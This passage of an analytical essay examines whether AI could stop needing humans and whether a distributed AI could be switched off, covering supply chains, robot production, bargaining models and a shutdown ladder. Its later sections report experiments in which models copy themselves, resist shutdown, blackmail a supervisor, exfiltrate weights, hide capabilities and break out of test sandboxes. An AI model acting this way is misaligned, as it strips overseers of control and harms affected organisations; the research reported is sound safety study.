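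Political scientists disagree about whether oil has this effect. *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (Haber and Menaldo, 2011) argues that extracting resources doesn't make democracy less likely, according to a summary by Michael Levi of the Council on Foreign Relations. Others find good evidence that oil helps existing dictatorships last longer. The disagreement may partly be about timing, because oil seems to have protected dictators mainly since the 1970s, when producing countries took over their oilfields from foreign companies. If so, a government would have to collect the profits from AI before it could stop depending on its taxpayers. A country that rented all its AI from foreign companies might gain little.

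There are also clear exceptions. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?*, an article in the Journal of International Affairs, notes that Norway, Canada and Denmark are major oil producers and stable democracies. In Latin America, countries with oil have on average been more democratic than their neighbours, and dictatorships with oil were more likely to become democracies. Norway discovered its largest early oilfield in 1969, when it already had a long democratic tradition and a capable civil service. UCLA Luskin's *Can Norway Keep Its Democratic Edge Amid Rising Inequality?* reports that Norway's government was still highly accountable in 2025, although trust in institutions was declining.

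Norway's government receives a great deal of money from oil rather than from its citizens' work, and the country has remained a democracy, which is encouraging for countries that have strong institutions before advanced AI arrives. But Norwegians still have jobs, pay taxes and serve in the army, so their government still needs them. Oil can replace part of a state's tax revenue, but Kulveit and colleagues worry that AI could replace its workers and soldiers as well.

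A dictator who lives on oil revenue still depends on the workers who produce the oil. In the autumn of 1978, Iran's oil workers went on strike and production collapsed. The shah left the country in January 1979. A ruler whose income came from AI would be safer from such a strike only if AI also maintained the computers it runs on.

### When the ruler's AI is the threat

The historian Yuval Noah Harari, in *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, argues that dictators should fear AI. No democratic revolution ever toppled a Roman emperor, he says, but powerful subordinates killed, overthrew or manipulated dozens of them. Svolik found that insiders removed about two-thirds of the modern dictators whose fall he could explain, which supports Harari's point. An AI adopted by a dictator would be another powerful subordinate, more capable than any general.

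An AI could take control of an autocracy by manipulating its ruler, without having to attack him. Harari says that when one person holds all the power, whoever controls that person controls the empire. Autocrats tend to be paranoid, which makes them easy to manipulate, and he thinks that for an AI this would be like "stealing candy from a baby". In a democracy, the AI would have to influence many people and institutions that can correct one another's mistakes.

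*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) also predicts that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run. Such states rely heavily on threats, which can't frighten an AI into confessing or complying. They would also have more unemployed and discontented citizens, though these citizens would be less dangerous to a ruler whose police were machines.

Harari's argument depends on the AI having goals of its own or secretly serving somebody else. Roman generals overthrew emperors because they wanted power or feared for their lives. An AI that reliably did what the ruler wanted would have neither motive, and it could protect him from generals who had one. As developers get better at making AI obedient, Harari's warning becomes weaker and people should take Forethought's more seriously.

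A ruler may also overestimate how obedient his AI is. Davidson thinks a president who knew his AI was misaligned would be unwise to give it control of a robot army. A president who wrongly trusted his AI might stage a successful coup and later lose power to it. His subjects would be no freer, and the AI would already have an army and a government that needed no human staff.

### A ruler with AI and an AI alone

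A ruler with an obedient AI army would be much harder to overthrow than an ordinary dictator, but he would still have a human body that could be captured. In January 2026 American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in a raid that reportedly involved AI, as Steckler notes. They had to find only one man, but a rogue AI might have copies in many places.

The ruler would also die eventually. Someone else would then have to command his robots, and an heir who knew he was next might be tempted to take power early. Forethought worries that a ruler could avoid this problem by ordering his AI to keep pursuing his goals after his death. If the AI accepted no new orders, his country would have something close to Musk's immortal dictator, even though the AI had never disobeyed anyone.

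A ruler's robot army would need some way to recognise his orders. An enemy who could forge those orders might gain the whole army at once, whereas someone plotting against an ordinary dictator has to win over human officers who might report the plot. An AI acting for itself would have no human master to impersonate, though people could still try to hack it.

A sensible ruler would probably also keep a way to switch his AI off, since he would be in danger if it turned on him. His opponents could try to capture the switch or bribe the technicians who maintained it. An AI acting for itself would have a strong reason to remove the switch, but it could do without the technicians only if it could do their work.

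## Whether an AI would still need people

Premise 3 is that an AI does for itself the work a government or company needs people for. This is false as long as the AI needs technicians, who could refuse to work for it. Much of the work of a government or company is done on computers, and AI already does a growing share of it. But keeping an AI running also takes physical work in server rooms, power stations, factories and mines.

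### From the server room to the mine

Computers in large data centres often break down. Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, and attributed more than three-quarters of them to hardware. Software restarted the training almost every time, but it couldn't replace broken chips. Robots may soon do some of the physical work. TechRadar's *Meta is testing robot arms inside data centers* (2026) describes trials of robots that switch servers off and on and handle network connections. One worker feared that robots could take over 80 per cent of the human workload.

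An AI that wanted to grow, or to replace chips as they wore out, would also need chip factories. *The Closing Window* (2026) notes that a small number of plants make virtually all high-end AI chips. According to *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026), Nvidia and a few other companies design the chips, Micron and several Asian firms supply the memory, and companies such as ASML in the Netherlands supply the manufacturing equipment.

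The best-known chip maker is the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). According to *Pay No Attention to Those Engineers Behind the Curtain* (2025), TSMC uses diamond saws from Japan and sand from Brazil and North Carolina, and a single Dutch company makes all its photolithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. Globaia's *AI Chain*, an online atlas, divides the whole supply chain into 109 stages across 15 countries. It counts 32 of the stages as chokepoints, where one company, country or site controls most of the world's supply.

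A walkout would hurt an AI much sooner at some stages than at others. The timings here are rough guesses:

| Stage | What people do there | How soon an AI would suffer if they all stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Balance the grid, supply fuel, repair lines | Hours to weeks |
| Data centres | Replace parts, service the cooling | Days to months |
| Chip plants and their suppliers | Repair and adjust machines, make spare parts | Years, unless the AI wants to grow sooner |
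| Mines and refineries | Extract and purify quartz, copper and other materials | Years, once stocks run out |

If a tenth of an AI's working chips failed every year and nobody replaced them, 59 per cent would still work after five years. Miners and chip engineers therefore couldn't stop an AI quickly, though they could limit its growth. Electricity workers could stop it within days, but shutting down the whole grid would also cut off hospitals and water pumps.

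### Self-sufficient AI

Cotra proposed self-sufficient AI as a milestone in January 2026, partly because people couldn't agree on whether "artificial general intelligence" already existed. She defined it as a population of AI systems, together with their chips, power stations, factories and robots, that could keep copying itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. The AIs would have to repair everything they relied on. To keep growing, they would have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, make the wafers into chips and build new data centres. Over time they would also have to find new sources of energy and materials, and perhaps protect themselves against solar storms.

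An AI could have all the skills it needs to survive without people and still depend on them. If people still maintained the power stations, for example, an AI that knew how to do the work might not be able to build enough robots to take over before the electricity failed. Cotra doesn't expect this gap to last long, because AI companies and chip makers have strong reasons to automate their own work, and she doubts that regulation or old habits would delay them by more than a couple of years. She thought a self-sufficient AI population was possible within five years and more likely than not within ten.

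A misaligned AI would have to be able to survive without people before it killed everyone, or it would destroy itself too. It wouldn't need that ability to take power. Cotra thinks AI systems could plausibly take over the world and keep firm control while people still did essential physical work for them.

In a later post on her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra described three stages in AI's progress towards doing better without people. AI reaches "adequacy" in an industry when some production would continue if all the people were removed. Farming is not there yet, because if all farm workers vanished today, the tractors would stand idle and output would fall to zero. AI reaches "parity" when removing it would do more damage than removing the people, and "supremacy" when output would rise without people. She expected AI to reach adequacy in AI research within a couple of years, and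 parity a couple of years after that. She expected the industries that make and power AI to follow, once manufacturers had built enough robots and other machines for AI to operate.

### Why Cotra and Lee disagree

In 2026, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee debated these forecasts in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation organisation METR, repeated that self-sufficient AI was more likely than not within 10 years. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, gave it less than a 10 per cent chance within 20 years. His median forecast was 50 years, and he thought there was a 10 or 20 per cent chance that it would never happen.

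Cotra and Lee differ partly over why today's humanoid robots aren't very useful. Cotra thinks the main problem is that the robots aren't clever enough. If she is right, better software could make thousands of existing robots useful almost at once. Lee thinks their bodies aren't good enough either. A human hand has many touch sensors and can pick up an egg without crushing it. For a robot, that is much harder than dancing.

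Clara Collier, who moderated the exchange, raised the roboticist Rodney Brooks's argument that engineers can't collect the data to train a robot's touch because they don't yet have sensors that record what a human hand feels. Robots might manage with different senses, as self-driving cars use lasers and radar to make up for what cameras miss. Lee also granted that clumsy robots could do most tasks if they were cheap and reliable, perhaps after people had fitted machines with bigger knobs.

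Lee puts more weight on durability and cost. A person can work for decades, and a cut finger heals. A prototype robot might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on its battery and need repairs after a few days. Lee visited the delivery company Starship six years earlier and found that its small robots worked well. He expected them to be everywhere soon, but they still aren't. Waymo's self-driving cars handled 99 per cent of situations correctly a decade ago, but the company is still years from replacing most taxis. Lee expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a working humanoid prototype to 100 million or a billion affordable robots.

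These examples may make him too pessimistic about the AI industry itself. Delivering lunches earns little money and robotaxis need permission to use public roads, but a company that could make more AI chips would have eager customers. But an AI would also need miners, loggers and people who repair telephone lines, and the profits from automating those jobs are less obvious. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to spread through such work much as general-purpose language models spread through office work.

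Lee also doubts that AIs would know everything they needed to. If everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but left the machines and textbooks behind, he thought the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the plants, because thousands of workers in Taiwan know things about particular machines that nobody has written down. TSMC's experience in Arizona supports him. In 2023 it delayed its first plant there, citing a shortage of skilled workers, and brought in technicians from Taiwan. Cotra replied that companies would train AI on this knowledge because it would be profitable. She also expects future AIs to learn well enough to work out the rest by trial and error.

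A superintelligence might not need humanoid robots. Cotra suggested that it could direct laboratory research to develop tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee thought that AIs might eventually manage something like this, but it could take decades. Evidence about today's robots is of little use in judging this possibility.

### What robots could do by late 2026

Production of humanoid robots is growing quickly. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates that manufacturers made about 16,000 in 2025 and that production had been doubling every six months. *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (Counterpoint Research, 2026) counted more than 22,000 shipped in the first half of 2026. *The global humanoid robot index* (HumanoidMegaHub) reports another 16,000 shipped in the third quarter, with most of the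 growth coming from theme parks, shops and public venues.

Few humanoid robots do the work that keeps an AI running. Industrial and professional users bought only about 7,000 in 2025 (Kitson, *Seven thousand humanoid robots sold worldwide in 2025*, 2026). Most humanoid robots are still in laboratories and showrooms (Sellers, *Humanoid robots are starting real jobs*, 2026). One of the larger plans would put up to 1,000 in warehouses over four years if trials succeed (Robotics & Automation News, *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots*, 2026).

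Simpler machines are far more common. The International Federation of Robotics' *117,000 Transport and logistics' robots lead as top application* (2026) puts the number of industrial robots in use at 5 million. But these mostly work alongside people. Even South Korea, which has the most robots per worker of any country, has more than nine employees for every industrial robot, based on figures in the federation's *New World Robotics Data*.

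The founder of the robot maker UBTech says humanoids in Chinese factories are only half as efficient as people, according to *Embodied AI*, a report by MERICS, a German research institute that studies China. The robots struggle to assemble cables and insert small parts, which are skills a data centre technician needs. They also cost 300,000 to 500,000 yuan each, and by one estimate the price would have to fall to 160,000 yuan for a factory to profit from them.

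Tests by the company Figure provide better evidence for Cotra's view that robots mainly lack intelligence. Salvador (2026) reports in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* that Figure tested its humanoids on household tasks in 30 homes they had never been in. They completed 56 per cent of the trials, compared with 9 per cent when they used a model trained without Figure's data on human behaviour. Better training made a very large difference, but the robots still failed too often to do a technician's job.

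AI has also started to train robots. Clark, in *Import AI 463*, describes ENPIRE, a system from Nvidia in which AI agents write control software for real robot arms and try again when the arms fail. The arms reached a 99 per cent success rate at putting pins in a box and cutting a zip tie. This worked because the system could automatically score each attempt and reset the scene, which would be much harder after a failed repair to a cooling pump. *JARVIS* (2026) presents an AI agent that designs, builds and tests circuit boards for power electronics, the equipment that supplies data centres and connects solar farms to the grid. The agent uses unmodified machines that were made for people.

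Chip plants are already highly automated. In the most advanced ones, vehicles on overhead tracks carry wafers between machines, and the staff mostly maintain and repair those machines. Lee thinks this limits what further automation could achieve, because the remaining jobs require judgement and rare knowledge. Cotra expects companies to try to automate further anyway, because TSMC isn't expanding fast enough to meet the demand she foresees for AI chips.

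Even after capable robots were developed, manufacturers would need time to make enough of them. Denain and Rivière found that one of the scarcest components is the precision reducer, a set of gears that lets a small motor move a heavy limb. Existing supplies would limit production to about 500,000 humanoids a year. They thought that if demand surged at the end of 2027, production could clearly reach 1.5 to 3 million a year by the end of 2030, and could plausibly reach 5 to 10 million. These estimates assume that human engineers run the expansion, and they mostly leave out robots that help to build other robots.

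The number of working robots depends as much on how long each one lasts as on how many are sold. At sales of 3 million a year, the world could keep 15 million robots working if each lasted five years, but only 750,000 if each lasted three months. Rising sales are therefore weaker evidence for Cotra's forecast than they appear, unless the robots are also lasting longer.

### Workers with earpieces

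An AI might not have to wait for robots to do physical work. Cotra suggested that people wearing cameras and earpieces could follow its instructions and do work they didn't understand. Lee agreed that an AI could run a whole society this way a decade or more before robots could do everything people do, though he hoped people wouldn't put up with it.

Cotra and Lee disagreed about how many people an AI would still need. Cotra thought a few thousand might be enough if millions of robots did the rest of the work. Lee thought it would take far more, perhaps tens of millions. A robot might do 99 per cent of a job at a mine in Chile, but somebody would have to be there to do the last 1 per cent, and there are jobs like this all over the world.

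Cotra guessed that it currently takes tens of millions of people to sustain the world's AI. She would like researchers to work out the real number and track how it falls.

The number of people an AI needs matters less if they are hard to replace. The American air traffic controllers lost their strike because the government had other trained people who could do the work. An AI that could talk anyone through a repair would have a much larger pool of replacements, so its workers would lose the leverage that skilled people have, even while the AI still needed workers.

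### What people's help is worth

The philosopher Aydin Mohseni has tried to calculate when an AI's need for people would be enough to protect them. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, imagines people and an AI dividing a fixed stock of resources, such as land, energy and materials. In the simplest version the AI cares nothing for people, and gives up resources only to get their help or to avoid being harmed. The result depends on four numbers:

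- θ (theta) is the AI's independence, the fraction of its output that it could still produce without people. Zero means it could produce nothing, and 1 means it would lose nothing.
- x̄ is the share of resources that sustains human work. If people get less than this, the AI loses their help.
- x_h is the share that keeps people as well off as they were before AI.
- γ (gamma) is the damage people could do to the AI if bargaining failed, as a fraction of the most it could ever produce.

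"Output" here means whatever the AI is trying to achieve, whether that is scientific knowledge or paperclips.

Mohseni measures people's welfare as 1 − e^(−sx), where *x* is their share of the resources and *s* is how productive those resources are in their hands. Before AI, people have all the resources, so *x* is 1. With *s* also set to 1, their welfare is 1 − e^(−1), or about 0.63. If AI raised *s* to 5, people could give up four-fifths of the resources and be as well off as before AI, because 5 × 0.2 is still 1.

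If the AI gives people a share *x* of the resources in return for their help, it produces a fraction 1 − *x* of its maximum. If it keeps everything and works without them, it produces a fraction θ. So it gains from a deal only if *x* is less than 1 − θ. People are better off than before AI only if *x* is more than 0.2, so a deal can benefit both sides only if θ is below 0.8. This result doesn't change if x̄, the minimum share that keeps people working, is 0.1, because any share above 0.2 already exceeds it.

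| Independence (θ) | Largest share the AI would give up for people's help | Can both sides gain? | Damage people must be able to do to get more than 20 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50 per cent | Yes | None |
| 0.85 | 15 per cent | No | More than 5 per cent of the AI's maximum output |
| 0.95 | 5 per cent, too little to keep people working | No | More than 15 per cent |
| 1 | Nothing | No | More than 20 per cent |

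When θ is 0.85, the AI still wants people's help. It would give them 10 to 15 per cent of the resources, which would keep them working but leave them worse off than before AI existed. With 10 per cent, their welfare would be about 0.39 instead of 0.63. They might accept because bargaining guarantees them only what they would have if no deal were reached, and by then the AI might be able to take much of their land and energy. An AI with enough bargaining power could impose these terms even if θ were zero and it could produce nothing without people.

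The AI's overall capability doesn't affect whether exchange can benefit both sides. An AI that became ten times as productive would produce ten times as much both with and without people's help, so their help would still be worth the same fraction of its output. Greater capability does make the damage people can do less important. If people can destroy 30 units of output, γ, the fraction of the AI's maximum output they can destroy, falls from 0.3 to 0.03 when that maximum rises from 100 units to 1,000.

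People could therefore lose their leverage well before AI reached Cotra's "supremacy". Adequacy roughly corresponds to θ rising above zero, and supremacy to θ passing 1. In the example, exchange stops protecting people at θ = 0.8, when removing them would still reduce the AI's output by a fifth.

### How far to trust the model

The figure of 0.8 depends on its assumptions and could easily be higher. If AI let people use resources twenty times as productively, they would need only 5 per cent of them. The limit would then depend on x̄, and exchange could work until θ reached 0.9. Mohseni accepts that with growth it takes fewer resources to satisfy people, but argues that they will always need some land, food and energy.

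In the model, a refusal to work also causes a permanent loss of output, although an AI might recover from it. Suppose a self-sufficient AI could produce only a tenth of its normal output if everyone stopped working. In the model, people would have enormous leverage over it, because θ is 0.1. But if the AI could double its output every year without them, it would reach 80 per cent of normal after three years. An AI planning for centuries might accept three years of low output so that it never had to bargain again, whereas a human ruler facing a general strike can seldom wait that long.

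An AI could be nearly independent of people and still need them for one thing it can't make. Robots might do 99 per cent of the work at every power station, but if people do the last 1 per cent and it is essential, the stations will stop without them. Independence would therefore rise in jumps as AI took over the last essential jobs, and people might keep strong leverage until late in the process and then lose it quickly.

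Mohseni assumes that AI becomes more independent of people as it becomes more capable. This is plausible over the long run, but new kinds of human work might keep appearing, and Lee's forecast implies that an extremely clever AI could depend on people for decades. Mohseni's conditions would apply whether that independence came sooner or later.

People may also not know how independent an AI is. If they would halt any AI they knew was highly capable, a capable AI that wanted to keep running would have a reason to perform badly on tests. Mohseni shows that aligned and misaligned AIs can both have this reason if hiding their abilities has little downside. He recommends monitoring how much of the labour, chips and power AI needs still comes from people. A count of robots at power stations, for example, would be harder for an AI to fake than a test score.

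### Refusing together

So far the argument has treated people as a single party in the bargaining. In practice an AI needs help from only some people, and Mohseni proves that this can leave them with no bargaining power. Suppose ten towns each have enough technicians to run an AI's power stations, and the AI needs only one town. If the first town demands a fifth of the resources, another will offer to do the work for less. The towns undercut one another until the winner gets no more than it would have had without a deal, even though the AI may depend entirely on technicians.

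If all ten towns bargained together, they could demand a share of everything the AI would lose without them. But each town would be tempted to make its own deal, and each would wait to see what the others did, like an officer deciding whether to join a revolt.

The fewer human helpers an AI needs, the closer to unanimous a refusal to help must be to stop it. An AI that needs 40 million helpers has to recruit one in every 200 people on Earth, while one that needs 10,000 has to recruit only one in 800,000. Even if only one person in a hundred would accept a job from an AI at war with humanity, it could find 10,000 workers by asking a million people, and with a million copies it could ask them all in a day. This is why Cotra thinks it matters so much whether an AI needs a million people or a thousand. At a thousand, a few people whom the AI had coerced, or who had willingly changed sides, could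 be enough.

An AI that was still hiding couldn't recruit so openly, because anyone who turned it down might report it. It would do better to work through front companies, as Karnofsky's AIs do, so that its helpers wouldn't know they were working for an AI.

An AI that still needed people could also use threats to make them work. Plantation owners in Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, relied on about half a million enslaved people for nearly all their income. This dependence gave the owners a reason to use violence to stop the enslaved from leaving or organising, and didn't lead them to treat those people well. The enslaved gained real leverage only in 1791, when they rose up together in large numbers. An AI with good surveillance might detect plans for such a revolt much earlier than the planters did.

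Refusing to cooperate with an AI works best at chokepoints, where the AI can't go to a competitor. The company that makes the photolithography machines is in a much stronger position to refuse than any one town of technicians. Governments can also monitor the production of new AI chips more easily while only a few plants make them, though *The Closing Window* warns that this would become much harder if production spread.

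A chokepoint in something an AI depends on gives leverage only to whoever controls it. In an example Mohseni worked out, a small elite controls what the AI depends on. The elite stays better off than before AI until the AI is nearly independent of people, even if the AI cares about nobody. Everyone else becomes worse off much earlier, unless the AI cares about them a great deal. An AI might also find it easier to win over a few executives or officials than a whole population.

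### Trade with AIs

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue that AIs should have the right to make contracts and own property, so that trade can help keep the peace. Without these rights, an AI whose goals conflict with people's has nothing to lose by attacking them, and people have reason to attack it first. If AIs had these rights, both sides could profit from repeated trade, and either would lose that income by starting a fight.

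Suppose trade with people is worth one unit a year to an AI, and seizing their property would bring it a one-time gain of 15 units, after allowing for the risks. If the AI values each year's income at 95 per cent of the previous year's, all its future trade is worth 1/(1 − 0.95), or 20 units, so it keeps trading. If people's work becomes half as valuable to it, the total falls to 10 and it does better by attacking.

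The proposal therefore works best for AIs that still need people. Salib and Goldstein set aside the most capable AIs, which, as Mohseni quotes them, "may simply not need anything from humans". Under the principle of comparative advantage, two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything, so people could still add something to such an AI's output. But their contribution might be worth less than the resources they need to live well.

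Trade has another difficulty if the AI is becoming stronger. It might promise to keep today's terms forever, but people could not enforce the promise once it no longer needed them. They might therefore halt its development, even though both sides would gain from continuing if the promise were reliable. Mohseni concludes that people should set up ways to bind an AI to future terms while they can still halt it. If another AI enforces those terms, people will have to trust that one instead.

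### An AI that needs nobody

The researcher Matthew Barnett is more hopeful about AI independence in *Consider granting AIs freedom* (2024). As Mohseni summarises it, an AI that no longer needs people also has less reason to harm them. The planters of Saint-Domingue used violence because they needed labour, and an AI with its own robots would not have that motive. Barnett also points out that people who only want to consume would be cheap to satisfy in a very rich economy. An AI with a limited goal could achieve it and leave people alone.

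Mohseni agrees that people would lose nothing if an independent AI could get what it wanted without touching anything of theirs. But it might harm them without hating or fighting them, by outbidding them for land and energy. Owners of horses and mules in the United States bore the animals no ill will, but had better uses for the pasture once tractors and motor vehicles had replaced them. The number of horses and mules fell from about 25 million in 1920 to about 3 million in 1960.

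Whether Barnett is right depends mostly on whether the AI's goal has a limit. If more resources always help the AI, anything it leaves to people means less for its own goal, so it would have to care about them to leave them anything. Mohseni's model gives the AI's concern for people a weight between 0 and 1. In the example with x_h at 0.2, an AI that could produce 10 units with all the resources would need a weight of at least 0.76 to leave people better off than before, and one that could produce 100 units would need at least 0.97. The exact figures depend on how one measures each side's gains, but the minimum approaches 1 as the AI becomes more capable. The minimum would stay lower if the AI's goal had a limit.

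Even an AI with a limited goal might leave people food and comfort but not the power to correct it. The more likely people are to use that power, the more reason the AI has to resist, and the more it would have to care about them to let them keep it. If it didn't care enough and no longer needed their work, their only leverage would be the damage they could still do to it, for instance by cutting off its electricity.

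## Whether an AI spread over many computers could be switched off

A power cut leaves an AI's weights intact, so whether it counts as switching the AI off depends on what people want to achieve. They might want to stop the AI from serving customers, to shut down every running copy, including unauthorised ones, or to destroy every copy of the weights so that nobody can start the AI again.

Developers often stop services. In August 2025 OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it released GPT-5, then restored it for paying customers within days because so many people complained. OpenAI could restore it because it still had the weights. Anthropic has promised to keep the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. To eliminate one of these models permanently, a developer would have to delete its own backups and make sure that nobody else had a copy.

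There is no hope of switching off every copy of an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download. The Chinese company Alibaba has published many of its Qwen models this way. Alibaba could take down the files, but nobody knows how many people already have them.

### What it takes to run a model

A model runs at a useful speed only if its weights fit in the memory of the chips that run it. The largest version of Meta's Llama 3 has 405 billion weights, which take up 405 gigabytes if each is stored as one byte. A single server with eight H100 chips has 640 gigabytes of memory, enough to run the model. Meta trained it on 16,384 of these chips, about two thousand times as many.

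Training a model takes far more hardware than running it, because the model has to work through trillions of words in a few months. The chips must also constantly exchange the adjustments they make to the weights, so developers put them close together and connect them with very fast cables. Copies of a finished model don't have to exchange anything, and can run in different buildings or on different continents. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) point out in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* that a model can therefore run in many more places than it could have been trained in, and that these places are smaller and harder to notice.

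The leading developers don't publish the size of their best models, but a model with 2 trillion weights of one byte each would need at least 25 H100s, which in practice means four servers. Once the servers had loaded the weights, they could run many copies at once. But if police seized three of the four, the remaining server could hardly run any, because most of the weights would not fit in its memory.

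Large models also take time to move. At one gigabit per second, 2 trillion bytes of weights would take about four and a half hours to leave a data centre. If the data centre limited outgoing traffic to a tenth of that speed, the transfer would take nearly two days. A patient thief could still steal the weights, but security staff would have longer to notice.

### Can models copy themselves?

*Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) explains that a language model normally can't read its own weights, so it can't copy itself the way an ordinary program copies a file. An AI agent, which is a model connected to software that lets it give commands to a computer, could copy the weights if they were on a disk it could reach. Developers who keep their models' weights private try to prevent this by running agents on machines without access to the weights.

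In 2025 Black, Stickland and colleagues published RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks that test the abilities an AI would need to copy itself. It would have to obtain money or computing power, copy its weights to outside computers, start running on new hardware and stay there for a long time. They tested five leading models and found that none posed a credible threat of copying itself, although the models succeeded at many of these steps and were improving rapidly.

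A year later, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) at the nonprofit Palisade Research tested the whole process at once in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*. They told agents to break into another computer, install a model there and get it to answer questions. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 6 per cent of the runs in which it didn't refuse. Opus 4.6, released nine months later, succeeded in 81 per cent. OpenAI's models improved from 0 to 33 per cent in seven months, though the newer one, GPT-5.4, refused more than half the time.

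Claude and GPT had no access to their own weights in these tests, so Air and colleagues gave them a Qwen model to install instead. The Qwen models copied themselves, and one that needs only a single chip succeeded in a third of the runs in which it didn't refuse. In a longer experiment, this model copied itself from a computer in Canada to one in the United States. The new copy broke into a computer in Finland, and the copy there broke into one in India. This took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and nobody helped after the first instruction.

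Air and colleagues had made this much easier than it would be in the real world. They built each target with one simple weakness and no defences, and told the agent where to find it. Each target also had chips powerful enough to run the model, which few computers on the internet have. Air and colleagues think finding suitable servers to break into is probably the main obstacle to an AI copying itself outside the laboratory.

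They also tested only whether models could copy themselves when told to, so they don't show whether a model would try without instructions. Air and colleagues cite a report by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, which had seen no spontaneous attempts in its tests. In an experiment by other researchers, Claude 3 Opus tried to copy out its weights in 35 to 80 per cent of trials after training on documents that said its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests, and in 0.5 per cent without that training.

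Palisade's director, Jeffrey Ladish, drew a much stronger conclusion, that we are "rapidly approaching the point" at which nobody could stop a rogue AI, because it could copy itself to thousands of computers (quoted in Landymore, *Be Fruitful and Multiply*). The tests support his claim about copying better than his claim about shutdown. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* cites an earlier paper arguing that an AI's goals, persistence and access to tools matter far more than whether it can start another copy.

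### Do models resist shutdown?

An AI that could be switched off might still try to prevent it. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues ran the most comprehensive test so far, and *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) examines their results in detail. Schlatter's team gave thirteen models a series of maths problems. Partway through, they told each model that asking for the next problem would run a program that shut it down. A model counted as resisting if it managed to answer further problems anyway. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted between 88 and 95 per cent of the time.

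These models had instructions to finish the problems, and nobody had told them that the shutdown mattered more. When Schlatter and colleagues told them to allow the shutdown, GPT-5 stopped resisting and o3 resisted only 2 per cent of the time, but Grok 4 still resisted 72 per cent. Grok 4's rate fell to 2 per cent only after the researchers told it that shutting down took priority over every other instruction.

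Google DeepMind researchers found that they could eliminate the resistance in three leading models by explaining to them how to shut down. The resistance also disappeared when the researchers told a model why it was being shut down, even though the reason was that a more capable system would replace it. Thorstad therefore doubts that the original results are strong evidence that models resist a request when the request and the reasons for it are clear. He adds that the results come from a single task in which nobody would have been harmed, and that the resistance came largely from one model, Grok 4.

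His criticism is fair but a little too comforting. An operator trying to stop an AI in an emergency may not have time to find the wording that works. Unclear instructions also don't explain the result of another experiment as easily. In it, Claude 4 read fictional emails which revealed that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut it down. Claude threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown.

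Instrumental convergence is one theoretical reason to expect an AI to resist being switched off, and Thorstad examines another, from the philosopher Elliott Thornley. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that someone will press an AI's off switch, and the AI can reduce this to 10 per cent by interfering. If it values finishing its work at 1 and being shut down at 0, interfering raises its expected value from 0.5 to 0.9. Thornley proved that, under certain assumptions, any agent that would rather keep running will interfere like this, and any that would rather be shut down will itself try to press the switch.

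One of those assumptions is that the AI doesn't mind interfering with the switch. Thorstad gives the example of his dog, which picks up something disgusting on a walk and drops it when he tells it to. The dog would rather eat the thing, but it also prefers to drop it once he objects. A developer might train an AI to have a similar preference about being switched off.

An AI's resistance to being shut down matters most when it can interfere with the shutdown mechanism. In Schlatter and colleagues' test, the shutdown program was on a computer that the model could control. The people who run a data centre can stop a model without its cooperation, as long as they know which machines it is on and the AI hasn't taken over the controls.

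### Break-ins during tests

In 2026 several AI agents got out of companies' test environments. Anthropic disclosed four such incidents involving Claude between 30 July and 9 September, and examined them in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Testers had told the models that their targets were simulated, but a configuration mistake gave the models internet access, and they broke into real organisations' systems. One model, Claude Mythos 5, put a malicious package in a public software library.

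Anthropic found no sign that the models had tried to hide what they were doing. It still called their behaviour misaligned, because they had ignored evidence that the systems were real and had carried on recklessly with their tasks. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were also working towards a goal people had given them. According to ABC News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (2026), the security researcher Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade called that attack negligence, and the computer scientist Vishal Misra blamed extremely lax security. If they are right, better-run tests would have prevented the break-ins, though a dangerous AI would benefit from the same carelessness.

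An AI agent can break into a company's systems more easily than it can move its model there. It can damage another computer by sending commands while the model still runs on its developer's servers, so the developer can stop the attack by stopping the model. Anything the agent left behind, such as a malicious package, will stay until somebody removes it. The developer would lose this control if the model ran somewhere else. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of new technology, told the Associated Press that an AI might arrange to run on a cloud company's hardware, either paying its own bills or running without the knowledge of the people who paid them.

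### From monitoring to the power switch

In a paper published by Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab in October 2026, Colgan and colleagues examine how American authorities could stop an AI that had escaped its operator's control. They arrange the possible responses on a six-rung ladder, with the most precise and least costly at the bottom.

| Rung | Who would act | Why it may fail |
|---|---|---|
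| 1. Detect and monitor the AI's activity | Developer, or the company using the AI | The AI hides what it is doing, or nobody is watching closely enough |
| 2. Disconnect it voluntarily and cancel its passwords and accounts | Developer, cloud company | It has accounts that nobody knows about |
| 3. Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running on hardware the developer doesn't control |
| 4. Shut down the building | Data centre operator | The operator refuses, doesn't answer or is no longer in control, and a court order takes time |
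| 5. Force network companies to disconnect it | Internet carriers and exchanges, data centre operator | One missed connection is enough, and the legal powers are unsuitable or untested |
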